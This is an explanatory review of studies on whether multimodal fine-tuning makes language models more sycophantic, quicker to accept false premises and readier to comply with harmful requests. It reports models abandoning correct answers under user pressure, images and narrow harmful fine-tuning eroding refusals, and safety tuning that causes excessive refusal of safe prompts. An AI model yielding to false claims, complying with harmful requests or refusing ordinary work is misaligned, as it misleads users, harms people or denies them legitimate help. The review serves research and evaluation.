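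The strongest requests test instruction-following as well as belief, because a model that writes a report confirming a falsehood may be following an instruction to write persuasively. GPT-OSS 20B also judged every response, including its own. Its verdicts agreed well with human annotators on a sample of about 400, and with a second judge, Qwen3-8B, on the responses from GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3-32B.

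### Questions that make no sense

BullshitBench asks questions with no sensible answer. According to Arena, a site that ranks AI models, the benchmark has 100 questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics that combine real technical terms in meaningless ways. Three AI judges decide whether each response clearly rejects the question, raises some doubts but still engages with it, or accepts it.

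Across 88 combinations of models and settings, mostly from early 2026 or before, the rate of clear rejection ranged from 2% to 91%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest. Qwen 3.5 reached 78%, GPT-5.4 48% and Gemma 3 27B 3%. Extra reasoning did not reliably help, and it made results worse for several model families. Arena suggests that reasoning training rewards models for solving whatever problem they receive.

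The critique *BullshitBench v2* argues that the benchmark rewards outright refusal to engage, so the score partly reflects how bluntly a model responds as well as whether it notices nonsense. A model that spots the problem but then tries to guess what the user meant gets less credit. The judges also disagree with each other about a fifth of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which accepts images, scored high, while DeepSeek V3.2, a text-only model, rejected just 13% of the questions. However, these models differ in too many other ways for the ranking to show what multimodal training does.

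### The missing comparison

None of these three tests of false premises and nonsense has published scores for both a backbone and the multimodal model derived from it. *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline, including some with false premises, was also designed to compare language models in general. It is therefore unknown whether multimodal fine-tuning makes recent models easier to fool with text-only questions.

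A first test could use existing models. Sathyanathan and colleagues have tested Qwen3-32B, and the same typed requests could be given to the Qwen3-VL model of that size. These two models differ in post-training, so Vicuna and the language weights of LLaVA-1.5 would make a cleaner comparison, though they are older. If the multimodal model rejected fewer false claims even when the requests were worded neutrally, it might have lost knowledge or become more agreeable in general, and its accuracy on true claims would help distinguish the two. If both models did equally well on neutral requests but the multimodal model's rejection rate fell faster as the wording grew stronger, it would have kept the facts but become more likely to agree under pressure.

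## False premises and user pressure when an image is present

A picture gives a model something to check a user's claim against. If a user calls a red train blue, the model doesn't need to recall anything about trains to object. It can still fail by misreading the picture, not using what it read, or going along with the user. Researchers have tested many models on false premises with images, but the main studies left out the backbone language models. These studies show how derived and native models behave, but they provide little evidence about whether multimodal fine-tuning caused that behavior.

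### The same hint with a picture and with a description

Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, compared how easily a user's hint sways a model given an image and a model given only a description. They took yes/no questions about the existence, number, position and colour of objects from MME, a benchmark of visual abilities. For each image, they wrote a description that contained the answer.

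Each question appeared once without a hint and in six other versions. In four, the user added a tentative opinion, right or wrong. In the other two, the conversation already contained an answer, and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Please answer again." The flip rate is how often the model's response differed from the one it gave without a hint.

| Model | Flip rate with images (%) | Flip rate with descriptions (%) |
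|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 19.4 | 13.5 |
| InternVL2-76B | 13.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 15.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 12.4 | 7.5 |

Pi and colleagues call this difference the "sycophantic modality gap". The rate also counts wrong answers that a model corrected after a correct hint, so not every flip is sycophancy. Most of the models made more mistakes with images, so they had more answers to correct. Before any hint, InternVL2-76B scored 683 out of 800 with images and 795 with descriptions.

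Those initial mistakes don't explain the whole gap. When the user suggested a wrong answer, InternVL2-76B's score fell to 440 with images and stayed at 795 with descriptions. Before any hint, GPT-4o scored about the same with images and with descriptions (677 and 690), yet it changed its answers more often with images.

A bigger problem is that the descriptions state the answer outright. A model has to interpret a photograph of a boy in a blue shirt, but a sentence describing the shirt gives it the color. The experiment therefore shows a gap between how one model handles two kinds of input, a form of cross-modal misalignment, and not that training eroded the backbone's skepticism. To test for erosion, researchers would have to give the backbone the same descriptions and hints. InternVL2-76B's flip rate of 0.1% leaves little room for a large loss on text this simple. However, text doesn't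 always make a model more resistant to pressure. When the user rejected a correct answer, InternVL2-8B's score fell to 313 with images and to 128 with descriptions.

### Is low confidence the cause?

Pi and colleagues think the usual order of training makes a model more likely to yield to user pressure about an image. The backbone first learns from an enormous amount of text, and the later training on images is much shorter. They think this leaves the model less confident in the information it gets from an image.

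To test the idea, they lowered the resolution of the images in 11 sets of MME questions. LLaVA-NeXT-8B's flip rate rose from 18.6% at full resolution to 21.0% at a quarter of that resolution and 22.3% at a sixteenth. InternVL2-76B's rose from 11.1% at full resolution to 12.5% at a sixteenth, while Qwen2-VL-72B's barely changed, from 10.8% at full resolution to 10.9% at a quarter.

These effects are small, and the experiment didn't measure confidence. A blurred image also contains less information, so it is more reasonable to defer to a user who may have a better view. InternVL2-76B is the most useful case because it scored the same without a hint at full resolution and at a sixteenth of it, so lower accuracy can't explain its extra flips. Even in that case, nothing links the low confidence to the order of training. The account also fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' finding that the fully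 trained LLaVA-1.5 was almost as confident with images as with accurate descriptions.

### How a model becomes stubborn

Pi and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of fine-tuning a model on conversations in which the user is wrong and the model keeps to the right answer. They measured the sycophancy rate, which is the share of right answers that the model changed to wrong ones after a user misled it, and the correction rate, which is the share of wrong answers that it corrected after a correct hint.

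| Version of Qwen2-VL-7B | Sycophancy rate (%) | Correction rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.0 | 34.4 |
| Simple fine-tuning | 0.6 | 6.2 |
| Prompted to describe, reflect and answer | 35.1 | 60.0 |
| Trained to describe and answer | 1.6 | 10.2 |
| Trained to describe, reflect and answer | 3.5 | 28.9 |

Simple fine-tuning almost eliminated sycophancy, but mostly by training the model to ignore the user. LLaVA-1.5-7B became even more resistant to correction, and its correction rate fell from 41.7% to 2.2%. Qwen2-VL-7B also became slightly less accurate when given no hint, so the training had changed how often it deferred to the user without improving how well it interpreted images.

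The version trained to reflect describes the image first, then considers whether the user is misleading or correcting it, and then answers. It kept most of the original model's ability to accept corrections. Prompting the original model to follow the same steps made it much easier to sway, whether the user was misleading or correcting it.

### Questions about things the picture doesn't show

A user can also mislead a model without stating an opinion, by asking a question with a false premise. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, sorted such questions into 13 types, from missing objects and wrong colours to faulty logic. They tested only small open models. Overall scores for telling true premises from false ones ranged from 62.4% for LLaVA-OneVision to 75.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The models were right more often when they rejected a premise than when they accepted one. False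 premises made up 29% of those that Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted and 42% of those that LLaVA-OneVision accepted.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, tried to separate misreading an image from accepting a false premise about it. For each of 258 photographs, they chose an object in the picture and a similar-looking one that was absent, such as a newspaper and a magazine. They then asked four questions: whether the newspaper was there, whether a magazine was there, where some unrelated absent object was, and where the magazine was. To answer the last two correctly, a model had to reject the premise that the object was there. The table shows the percentage of correct responses for four of the ten models, answering without reasoning.

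| Model | Is the real object there? | Is the look-alike there? | Where is the unrelated object? | Where is the look-alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.8 | 79.8 | 93.8 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 98.1 | 76.4 | 86.4 | 46.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.8 | 67.1 | 60.1 | 28.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96.5 | 62.8 | 19.4 | 1.9 |

Of the ten models, Qwen3.5-Plus did best on the last question and Gemma 3 4B did worst. Gemma's results show that misperceiving the image isn't the main problem. The model correctly said the look-alike was absent for 62.8% of the photographs, but it rejected the question about the look-alike's position for only 1.9%. So for at least 60.9% of the photographs, it denied that the object was there and also answered a question about where it was.

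Meta says it left the language weights of Llama 3.2 Vision unchanged, yet the model accepted the false premise about the look-alike more than half the time. If Meta is right, a model can be this easy to mislead even when multimodal training hasn't damaged its underlying language model.

These scores depend partly on which AI judge grades the responses. With a different judge, Seed-2.0-Lite's score on the last question fell from 68.6% to 54.3%, because the model often corrected the premise and then gave a position anyway. Qwen3.5-Plus, which had also picked the pairs of objects, stayed in first place.

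Accepting a false premise may also sometimes be a courtesy, as a person who hears "Where's the magazine?" may point to the newspaper. Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *FPCO-Dialog*, studied this in 1,080 conversations, each with ten questions about one object in an image. The first three questions describe the object correctly, and the other seven repeat the same mistake, such as calling a train a bus. Among 20 models, Qwen-VL-Max corrected the mistake most often (68.8% of responses) and a LLaVA-OneVision model least often (1.0%). Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected it in 58.8%.

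GPT-4o corrected 48.2% of the wrong descriptions, GPT-5 only 7.9% and GPT-5.4 29.4%. GPT-5 is unlikely to be so much worse than GPT-4o at telling a train from a bus, so the difference probably lies in how the models respond to errors they detect. When asked about the "bus on the tracks", GPT-5.4 replied that it appeared to be at a station platform, which is a useful answer even though it leaves "bus" uncorrected. Ma and colleagues therefore don't count going along with a wrong description as an error in itself.

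The models also corrected some types of mistake more often than others, averaging 56% for wrong identities, 41% for wrong attributes such as colours, and 15% for wrong locations. When a mistake was repeated, ten of the 20 models corrected it at least five percentage points less often at the last question than when it first appeared.

### Do models miss the mismatch or ignore it?

Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Senses Wide Shut*, studied the internals of models that process video and sound together. They used 500 film clips, each one to five minutes long, and wrote two questions for each clip, one about something visible and one about something audible. A second version of each question changed one detail to make it false. One question about the colour of a woman's dress mentions a man in a blue polo shirt, although his shirt is maroon. The model could choose one of four answers or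 say that the visual or audio detail was wrong.

Seven of the eight open models rejected at most 16.2% of false visual premises and 6.6% of false audio premises. Four of them never rejected a false audio premise. The same seven answered 54–75% of the ordinary questions correctly, so they could follow the clips reasonably well.

Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 94.0% of the false visual premises and 48.6% of the false audio premises, but it answered only about half of the ordinary questions correctly, partly because it also rejected true premises. Qwen3-Omni also tended to reject true premises. It rejected 72.8% of false visual premises when the two rejection options came last, and 43.5% when the options were in random order.

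To test whether the other models had detected the mismatch, Nguyen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each model's internal vectors to tell true premises from false ones. For visual premises, accuracy reached 86% in one model. Always choosing "true" would have scored about 67%, because two thirds of the examples had true premises. A classifier given only the question's wording scored 73.4%, presumably because some of the altered details read a little oddly.

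After the researchers removed what the wording could predict, accuracy in seven of the models was still 77–81% for visual premises, but only 65–70% for audio. The models therefore seem to contain some information about visual mismatches that doesn't reach their answers, though the evidence for sound is weak.

They then used a classifier's output to raise the scores of the two rejection options. Accuracy averaged over ordinary and misleading questions rose from 38% to 53%. Most models got worse at ordinary questions, and when the researchers limited that loss to three points, the gain shrank to about ten points. The classifier was trained on 500 labelled questions and could also use their wording, so we can't attribute all of the gain to knowledge that the model had but wasn't using.

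In *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026) propose instead that the models never conclude that the user's text is wrong, so they have no correct answer to hold back. They gave four models a chest X-ray with a mismatched report and asked whether the image supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. None ever chose "contradicts".

Classifiers could still distinguish matched pairs from mismatched ones, though only slightly better than chance. The researchers took the average difference between InternVL2-8B's vectors for the two kinds of pair and added it to the model's vectors as it answered. If the model had been detecting contradictions without reporting them, this might have made it report them. At the highest strength, "supports" fell from 89.8% to 83.1% and "inconclusive" rose from 8.5% to 16.9%, but the model still never chose "contradicts". When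 the researchers removed the "inconclusive" option, it chose "contradicts" for at most 3% of mismatched pairs, compared with 1.3% of matched ones.

These results are evidence against the idea that the models knew the correct answer and didn't give it, but they are only weak evidence that the models were uncertain. Qwen2-VL said the image supported the wrong report in at least 99% of cases and almost never hedged. Eldagla and colleagues also didn't check whether the models could read the X-rays. A model that can't tell a healthy lung from a diseased one has no correct answer to give, and may agree by default.

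The two accounts could both be right about different kinds of image, since reading an X-ray takes specialist skill and seeing the colour of a shirt doesn't. For everyday objects, Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence because they used the models' own answers rather than a trained classifier. When asked directly whether the object was there, the models often said it wasn't.

### Persuasive text against a clear picture

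A user may also argue at length for something that the image contradicts. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) began with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs and kept the 920 that all 11 tested models answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote messages arguing for a plausible wrong answer. Some messages only repeated the claim, while others used a logical argument, a claim of expertise or an emotional appeal.

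After one message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. After up to four messages, Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered 79.4% correctly, GPT-4o 66.5% and GPT-4o-mini 12.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had an advantage because it wrote the messages. Within each family of open models, larger models stayed more accurate. For example, the 1-billion-parameter InternVL3 ended at 25.9% and the 8-billion-parameter version at 50.1%.

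Logical arguments were the most persuasive on average, but GPT-4o was most vulnerable to simple insistence. Its accuracy after one message was 26.4% when the user merely insisted, compared with 80% to 87% for the three more elaborate approaches. The photograph was equally clear each time, so the drop can't come from failing to see it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy training to follow instructions makes such models give in to firm statements. Prompting the four proprietary models to examine the image carefully raised their average accuracy by only 4 to 9 points.

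The study used only questions that the models could answer, so lost knowledge is an unlikely explanation. However, it had no version with the image replaced by text, so it doesn't show that the models trust images less than written descriptions.

### Reasoning can make it worse

Zhang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, but leaving it on might not have helped. In *When Slower Isn't Truer*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models were less truthful than ordinary chat models when images and questions were misleading. They collected about 5,000 images, most of them deceptive, and wrote three questions for each. The first was plain, the second contained a misleading cue, and the third built on false statements. One question of the third kind claimed that horses were as intelligent as a five-year-old child, then asked whether they could now play the accordion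 while sitting. Average accuracy across more than 50 models fell from 81.9% on the plain questions to 55.4% on those with a misleading cue and 45.0% on those built on false statements.

To compare models more finely, they measured how far the correct option led the best wrong one. With $\ell(o)$ as a model's raw score for option $o$, and $o^*$ as the correct option, the lead is

$$A = \frac{\ell(o^*) - \max_{o \neq o^*} \ell(o)}{\max_o \ell(o) - \min_o \ell(o)}$$

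The lead runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the model favours the correct option. The misleading cue reduced it by 0.89 for the reasoning model QVQ-72B, 0.71 for a Mulberry model and 0.53 for Kimi-VL-Thinking. Each drop was larger than the corresponding chat model's.

Reasoning models were also trained differently, so this comparison alone can't isolate the effect of reasoning. In a second test that kept the weights the same, Fang and colleagues told five chat models to reason step by step, and accuracy fell in every one, by 2.8 to 8.3 points. They argue that a model commits to its first interpretation and then builds on it.

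Wang and colleagues found a similar effect. Across five models, average accuracy on questions about the position of an absent look-alike was 60.9% without reasoning and 40.2% with it. Qwen3.5-Plus, the best model without reasoning, dropped from 74.8% to 36.8%. In more than two thirds of the errors with reasoning, the same model had correctly answered that the object was absent when asked directly. In one case, the reasoning from Qwen3.5-Plus included the conclusion that the picture contained no licence plate but that an answer was required anyway, and its final answer placed the plate to the right of a street sign.

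Some training does make reasoning useful. Reflection let Pi and colleagues' model accept good corrections while resisting most bad ones. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to examine the premise before answering, rewarding sound reasoning as well as correct answers, and its overall score rose from 75.9% to 79.5%. Practice with that kind of question may account for part of the gain, because the same automatic process produced the training and test questions, and Li and colleagues did not train a version on the same questions without reasoning.

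## Refusal of harmful requests

Refusing a harmful request and correcting a false premise both mean not giving users what they ask for, so a derived model that has become more willing to answer may do both less often. It could also comply with more harmful requests because it has become worse at recognising harm. Researchers can separate these explanations by comparing its responses to harmful requests with its responses to harmless ones that sound dangerous.

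### An early comparison using typed requests

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for models from 2023, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5 against the Vicuna models it was built on, and MiniGPT-v2, another early vision-language model, against Llama 2-Chat. They gave every model the same typed requests without an image.

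The most informative test was XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones with alarming wording, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. A response counted as compliance if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a fixed list. Vicuna-7B complied with 9.5% of the unsafe prompts and 74.0% of the safe ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is derived from Vicuna-7B, complied with more of both, at 26.5% and 91.2%.

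### A lower threshold for answering

Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, can show whether the model lost the ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Suppose a model gives each prompt an internal score for how safe it seems, and answers if the score is above a threshold. Suppose also that the scores for safe and unsafe prompts follow two normal curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is

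$$d' = z(\text{safe compliance}) - z(\text{unsafe compliance})$$

where $z(p)$ is the point on a standard normal curve with a fraction $p$ of the curve below it. A larger $d'$ means better discrimination. The threshold, measured from the average unsafe prompt, is $-z(\text{unsafe compliance})$.

For Vicuna-7B, $d'$ is $0.64 - (-1.31) = 1.95$. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it is $1.35 - (-0.63) = 1.98$. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to percentages published by Zong and colleagues, who did not make this calculation themselves.

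| Model | Unsafe prompts answered (%) | Safe prompts answered (%) | $d'$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 9.5 | 74.0 | 1.95 | 1.31 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 26.5 | 91.2 | 1.98 | 0.63 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LoRA | 31.0 | 88.0 | 1.67 | 0.50 |
| Vicuna-13B | 5.5 | 75.2 | 2.28 | 1.60 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 10.0 | 85.2 | 2.33 | 1.28 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, LoRA | 14.5 | 86.0 | 2.14 | 1.06 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 3.0 | 68.4 | 2.36 | 1.88 |
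| MiniGPT-v2 | 16.5 | 88.8 | 2.19 | 0.97 |

Every derived model had a lower threshold than its backbone. Discrimination hardly changed in the fully trained LLaVA models, so the main change was in how readily they answered. With its own $d'$ and LLaVA's threshold, Vicuna-7B would have answered about 91% of the safe prompts, almost exactly the share that LLaVA answered.

The 7-billion-parameter LoRA version seems to have lost some discrimination, but its $d'$ dropped by only 0.28, and with this many prompts a difference of up to about 0.4 could be chance. The threshold fell by 0.68 from Vicuna-7B to LLaVA-1.5-7B, well beyond the difference of about 0.3 that could be chance. One pair of percentages per model can't show whether the two curves have equal width.

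The scoring method also affects the size of the change. When Zong and colleagues scored responses with Llama-Guard, a classifier that labels them as safe or unsafe, the share of unsafe XSTest prompts that drew a harmful response rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 11.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. For the fully trained 13-billion-parameter model, it stayed at 1.0%. They prefer the phrase list because Llama-Guard missed some harmful responses, including a fake product review. On AdvBench, whose requests are more plainly harmful, compliance as measured by the phrase list rose from 3.3% to 6.5% for the smaller LLaVA and from 0% to 19.0% for MiniGPT-v2.

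The prompt format may have put LLaVA at a disadvantage. Zong and colleagues measured its MMLU accuracy at 36.5%, which is unusually low, as was its score in Kim and colleagues' calibration study. However, its open-ended answers were about as good as Vicuna's, so a general breakdown is unlikely to explain why it complied with more harmful requests.

### Harmful examples in the training data

Llama-Guard flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's training data as unsafe, fewer than one in 2,000. Zong and colleagues removed them and retrained the models. In the fully trained 7-billion-parameter model, compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 26.5% to 22.5%, still more than twice Vicuna's rate. That drop amounts to eight prompts and could be due to chance. Compliance fell further in the LoRA version, from 31.0% to 21.5%. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA picks up a small number of harmful examples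 more easily than full training does. At 13 billion parameters, the fully trained model's compliance fell from 10.0% to 6.5%, one point above its backbone's rate.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) filtered both the text and the images in LLaVA's data before training Llama 2-Chat on it (*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*). The model's rate of harmful answers on SorryBench, a set of unsafe requests, still rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. Its refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts fell from 68.0% to 19.6%, so it too had become more likely to answer in general.

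The size of that second change is uncertain. In Zong and colleagues' test, the same backbone refused only about 32% of the safe prompts, less than half the rate that Lee and colleagues found. A difference in system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) could explain the gap. Both studies still suggest that harmful examples were not the main cause of the lost refusals. A more likely cause is that the assistant does what the user asks in the overwhelming majority of LLaVA's training examples.

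### What a small safety dataset restored

Zong and colleagues also built VLGuard, a training set of 2,000 images with about 3,000 requests and responses. It includes harmful images, harmful requests about harmless images, and ordinary questions. They either mixed it into LLaVA's training data, where it made up 0.3% of the second stage, or fine-tuned a finished model on it. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter models complied.

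| Model | Unsafe XSTest (%) | Safe XSTest (%) | Harmful request, harmless image (%) | Harmful image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 9.5 | 74.0 | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.5 | 91.2 | 87.5 | 72.6 |
| VLGuard mixed into training | 4.0 | 82.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| VLGuard afterwards, with 5,000 ordinary examples | 6.0 | 80.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| VLGuard afterwards, alone | 0.0 | 41.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

With VLGuard mixed in, the model answered fewer unsafe prompts and more safe ones than Vicuna, which gives a $d'$ of about 2.7. Tuning on VLGuard alone mostly made the model refuse more often in general, and it refused more than half of the safe prompts. The rates in the last two columns are near zero partly because the test examples came from the same image collections and automatic process as the training examples.

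Text-only safety data had a much narrower effect. It reduced LLaVA's compliance with AdvBench's typed requests from 6.5% to zero, but the model still answered 85.1% of harmful requests about harmless images. Refusals learned from text evidently didn't carry over to requests with images. Similarly, the speech model LLaMA-Omni refused typed requests but seldom refused spoken ones.

Lee and colleagues had less success with the same dataset, VLGuard. Mixing it into their training reduced harmful answers on SorryBench only from 26.2% to 15.8%, well above the backbone's 6.5%. Using it after visual training reduced harmful answers to zero, but the model then refused 73.2% of safe XSTest prompts. Zong and colleagues found a similar problem when they used VLGuard alone.

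### MultiTrust-X and irrelevant images

In *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 30 models on MultiTrust-X, their benchmark of 32 tasks covering truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy. They conclude that multimodal fine-tuning weakens the backbone's safety behaviour, but their evidence does not come from testing a backbone before and after fine-tuning.

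Zhang, Huang and colleagues compared two models based on Llama 2, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2. The first version of their benchmark, *MultiTrust* (2024), explains that MiniGPT-4 keeps its backbone frozen while mPLUG-Owl2 fine-tunes it. MiniGPT-4 refused to describe 34% of a set of pornographic and violent images, and mPLUG-Owl2 refused none. Yet mPLUG-Owl2 was better at recognising risks in pictures, at 81% against 43%. Fine-tuning may have improved its perception and removed its refusals. However, Zong and colleagues list mPLUG-Owl2's backbone as the plain Llama 2, not the chat version with safety training. If that is right, the model may have refused few requests even before fine-tuning.

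The benchmark's test of irrelevant images is more informative. Zhang and colleagues took tasks that need only text and added random noise, blocks of colour or unrelated photographs. In one task, they asked the model to reveal private information from earlier in the conversation. The table shows how often three models refused.

| Model | Text only (%) | With an irrelevant image (%) | With a relevant image (%) |
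|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 38.0 | 27.9 | 13.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 51.0 | 25.7 | 1.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | 100.0 | 66.8 | 24.0 |

Each model's weights were the same in all three conditions, so forgetting can't explain the drop in refusals. MiniGPT-4 is the clearest case. Because its backbone was frozen, it still refused every text-only request, but adding an image unrelated to the question made it refuse less often.

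The effect isn't universal, and these are only three of the 30 models. Across the benchmark, models refused an average of 93.8% of questions that invited stereotypes, even when shown related images. In other text tasks, irrelevant images changed scores but didn't consistently raise or lower them.

MultiTrust-X also independently evaluates VLGuard. After VLGuard tuning, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score for protecting private information rose from 26.8 to 75.2, while its score for basic perception and reasoning fell from 54.1 to 48.0. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the tuned model often apologised and refused even in low-risk situations. The tuning therefore had larger side effects than Zong and colleagues' own tests suggest.

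### Harmful fine-tuning of a model that already sees

A model's refusals and general conduct can also deteriorate when it learns from harmful answers. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on 1,500 pictures of faces with racist questions and answers. They then tested it on 150 typed prompts and 250 questions about everyday photographs, all unrelated to the training material. An AI judge scored the responses from 0 for harmless to 100 for severely misaligned. Gulati and Raval kept the worst of three responses to each question.

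The original model scored 1.4 on questions with images. With a large LoRA correction (rank 128), the average score was 70.7 on those questions and 41.2 on typed prompts. With a small one (rank 8), it was 39.1 with images and only 1.2 on typed prompts. A text-only safety test would therefore have missed almost all of the damage in the rank-8 model.

The cause was harmful training data, not the addition of vision, since Gemma3-4B could already process images. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the image at test time, because the typed prompts and the image questions covered different material. Every harmful training example also included a picture, so the image questions resembled the training data more than the typed prompts did.

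Gulati and Raval also report that making just 10% of the training data harmful produced a score of 39.1. They give the same score and margin of error for the rank-8 model, which they trained entirely on harmful data. One of the figures may be a mistake, so the claim about small amounts of harmful data needs checking.

### Eight model releases

Refusals can also change between versions of a commercial model. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 prompts to four models and later to their successors. Professional testers had written the prompts to elicit harmful answers. Half were text only, and the other half made equivalent requests using an image. Human raters judged how harmful each response was. The table shows how often the prompts succeeded.

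| Model | Text only (%) | With an image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 26 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 19 |
| Pixtral 12B | 63 | 61 |
| Pixtral Large | 60 | 50 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31 | 47 |
| Qwen Omni | 33 | 35 |

These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives some different figures for the older models, such as 4% for GPT-4o on typed prompts, but the appendix figures are consistent with the changes between versions that Ford and colleagues report.

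For GPT, the success rate with images tripled while the rate for typed prompts fell slightly, so testing only typed prompts would have missed the increase. Both rates rose for Claude, although the newer version still had the lowest rates of the four successors. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often, which may explain part of the increase in harmful responses. Different groups of raters judged the two generations, so small changes may reflect differences in their standards.

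All eight models already accepted images, and Ford and colleagues did not test any of the models' text backbones, so the changes between versions provide no evidence about the effect of adding vision. Those changes could come from new training data, different safety tuning or an effort to reduce unnecessary refusals.

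## Training choices that limit the loss, and repairs afterwards

Training on a small safety dataset restored many of LLaVA's refusals, so developers may be able to prevent or undo other losses with similarly little data. That depends on whether multimodal fine-tuning erased knowledge or only pushed the model towards a new kind of answer. If it only changed the kind of answer, further training on almost anything else may undo the change.

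### Do the losses last?

In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) taught the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision five skills in sequence: identifying birds, counting objects, answering questions about medical images, reading text in photographs and reading clocks. After each stage, they tested it on eight other visual benchmarks covering charts, documents, diagrams and everyday scenes.

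When all the weights were trained, the average on those eight benchmarks hardly changed after the bird stage (76.4 to 76.5) but dropped to 62.7 after the counting stage. It then rose to 73.9 after training on medical questions, which is very unlikely to have retaught the model to read charts. Similarly, the score for reading text in photographs fell from 76.6 to 59.0 during the counting stage and recovered to 74.6 before the model had trained on that skill.

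Zhu, Gong and colleagues suspected that counting had biased the model towards numbers. To check, they had it caption 100 images at various points in training. At each position in a caption, they recorded the highest probability the model gave to any of 38 number tokens, then averaged:

$$\text{Number bias} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{I \in \mathcal{B}} \frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{j=1}^{|\hat{y}|} \max_{v \in C}\, p(v \mid \hat{y}_{<j}, I)$$

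Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of images, $\hat{y}$ the caption for image $I$, and $C$ the set of number tokens. The bias jumped during the counting stage and fell after the medical questions, and the captions changed in the same way. One version described a pair of knitted boots before the counting stage, reported that there were two of them afterwards, and described them again after the medical stage.

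Across checkpoints and training methods, a higher number bias went with a lower score on the eight benchmarks (a rank correlation of −0.84). Longer training could independently raise the bias and lower the scores, so the correlation doesn't show that the bias caused the whole loss. The recovery also fell 2.5 points short, which could reflect real damage or a new bias from the medical data. All of the tests used images, and the model was already multimodal, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the model handles facts in text alone.

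In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used text-only models to separate the two kinds of loss more cleanly. They call it "spurious forgetting" when a model keeps its knowledge but can no longer apply it to a particular task. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

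They then fine-tuned the damaged model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The training half did not contain the answers to the test half, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. Instead, accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the model after 150 steps and to 96% for the model at the end of training, which shows that almost all of the facts were still in the model. The same test could be run on a derived model by training it briefly on some typed closed-book questions that its backbone could answer, then testing it on others.

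Zheng and colleagues saw a similar recovery in refusals. Training on ten examples that encouraged total obedience cut Llama 2-Chat's refusal rate on AdvBench from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals brought it back to about 99%. But AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would score just as well.

### Which weights to train

If most of the loss is a drift in the outputs, a developer can try to train only the weights that affect the outputs least. In each layer of these models, the MLP computes

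$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \big(\phi(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate and up matrices detect patterns in the input. The down matrix determines what the layer adds to the vector in response, and so which words become more likely. Zhu, Gong and colleagues reasoned that freezing the down matrix would limit the drift, as would training only the attention weights, which mainly move information between positions.

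In the table, the first number in each cell is the average gain on a skill right after training on it. The second is the change on the eight other benchmarks at the end of the sequence. Both are in points.

| Weights trained | LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +29.9 / −27.4 | +31.7 / −32.0 | +17.3 / −17.5 |
| Language model | +31.8 / −23.3 | +36.2 / −35.9 | +16.8 / −24.6 |
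| MLPs | +31.1 / −15.7 | +34.9 / −16.3 | +17.7 / −10.9 |
| MLPs, down matrix frozen | +30.5 / −2.1 | +28.0 / −8.7 | +16.8 / −4.6 |
| Attention | +24.9 / −0.6 | +28.3 / −7.7 | +16.1 / +0.6 |

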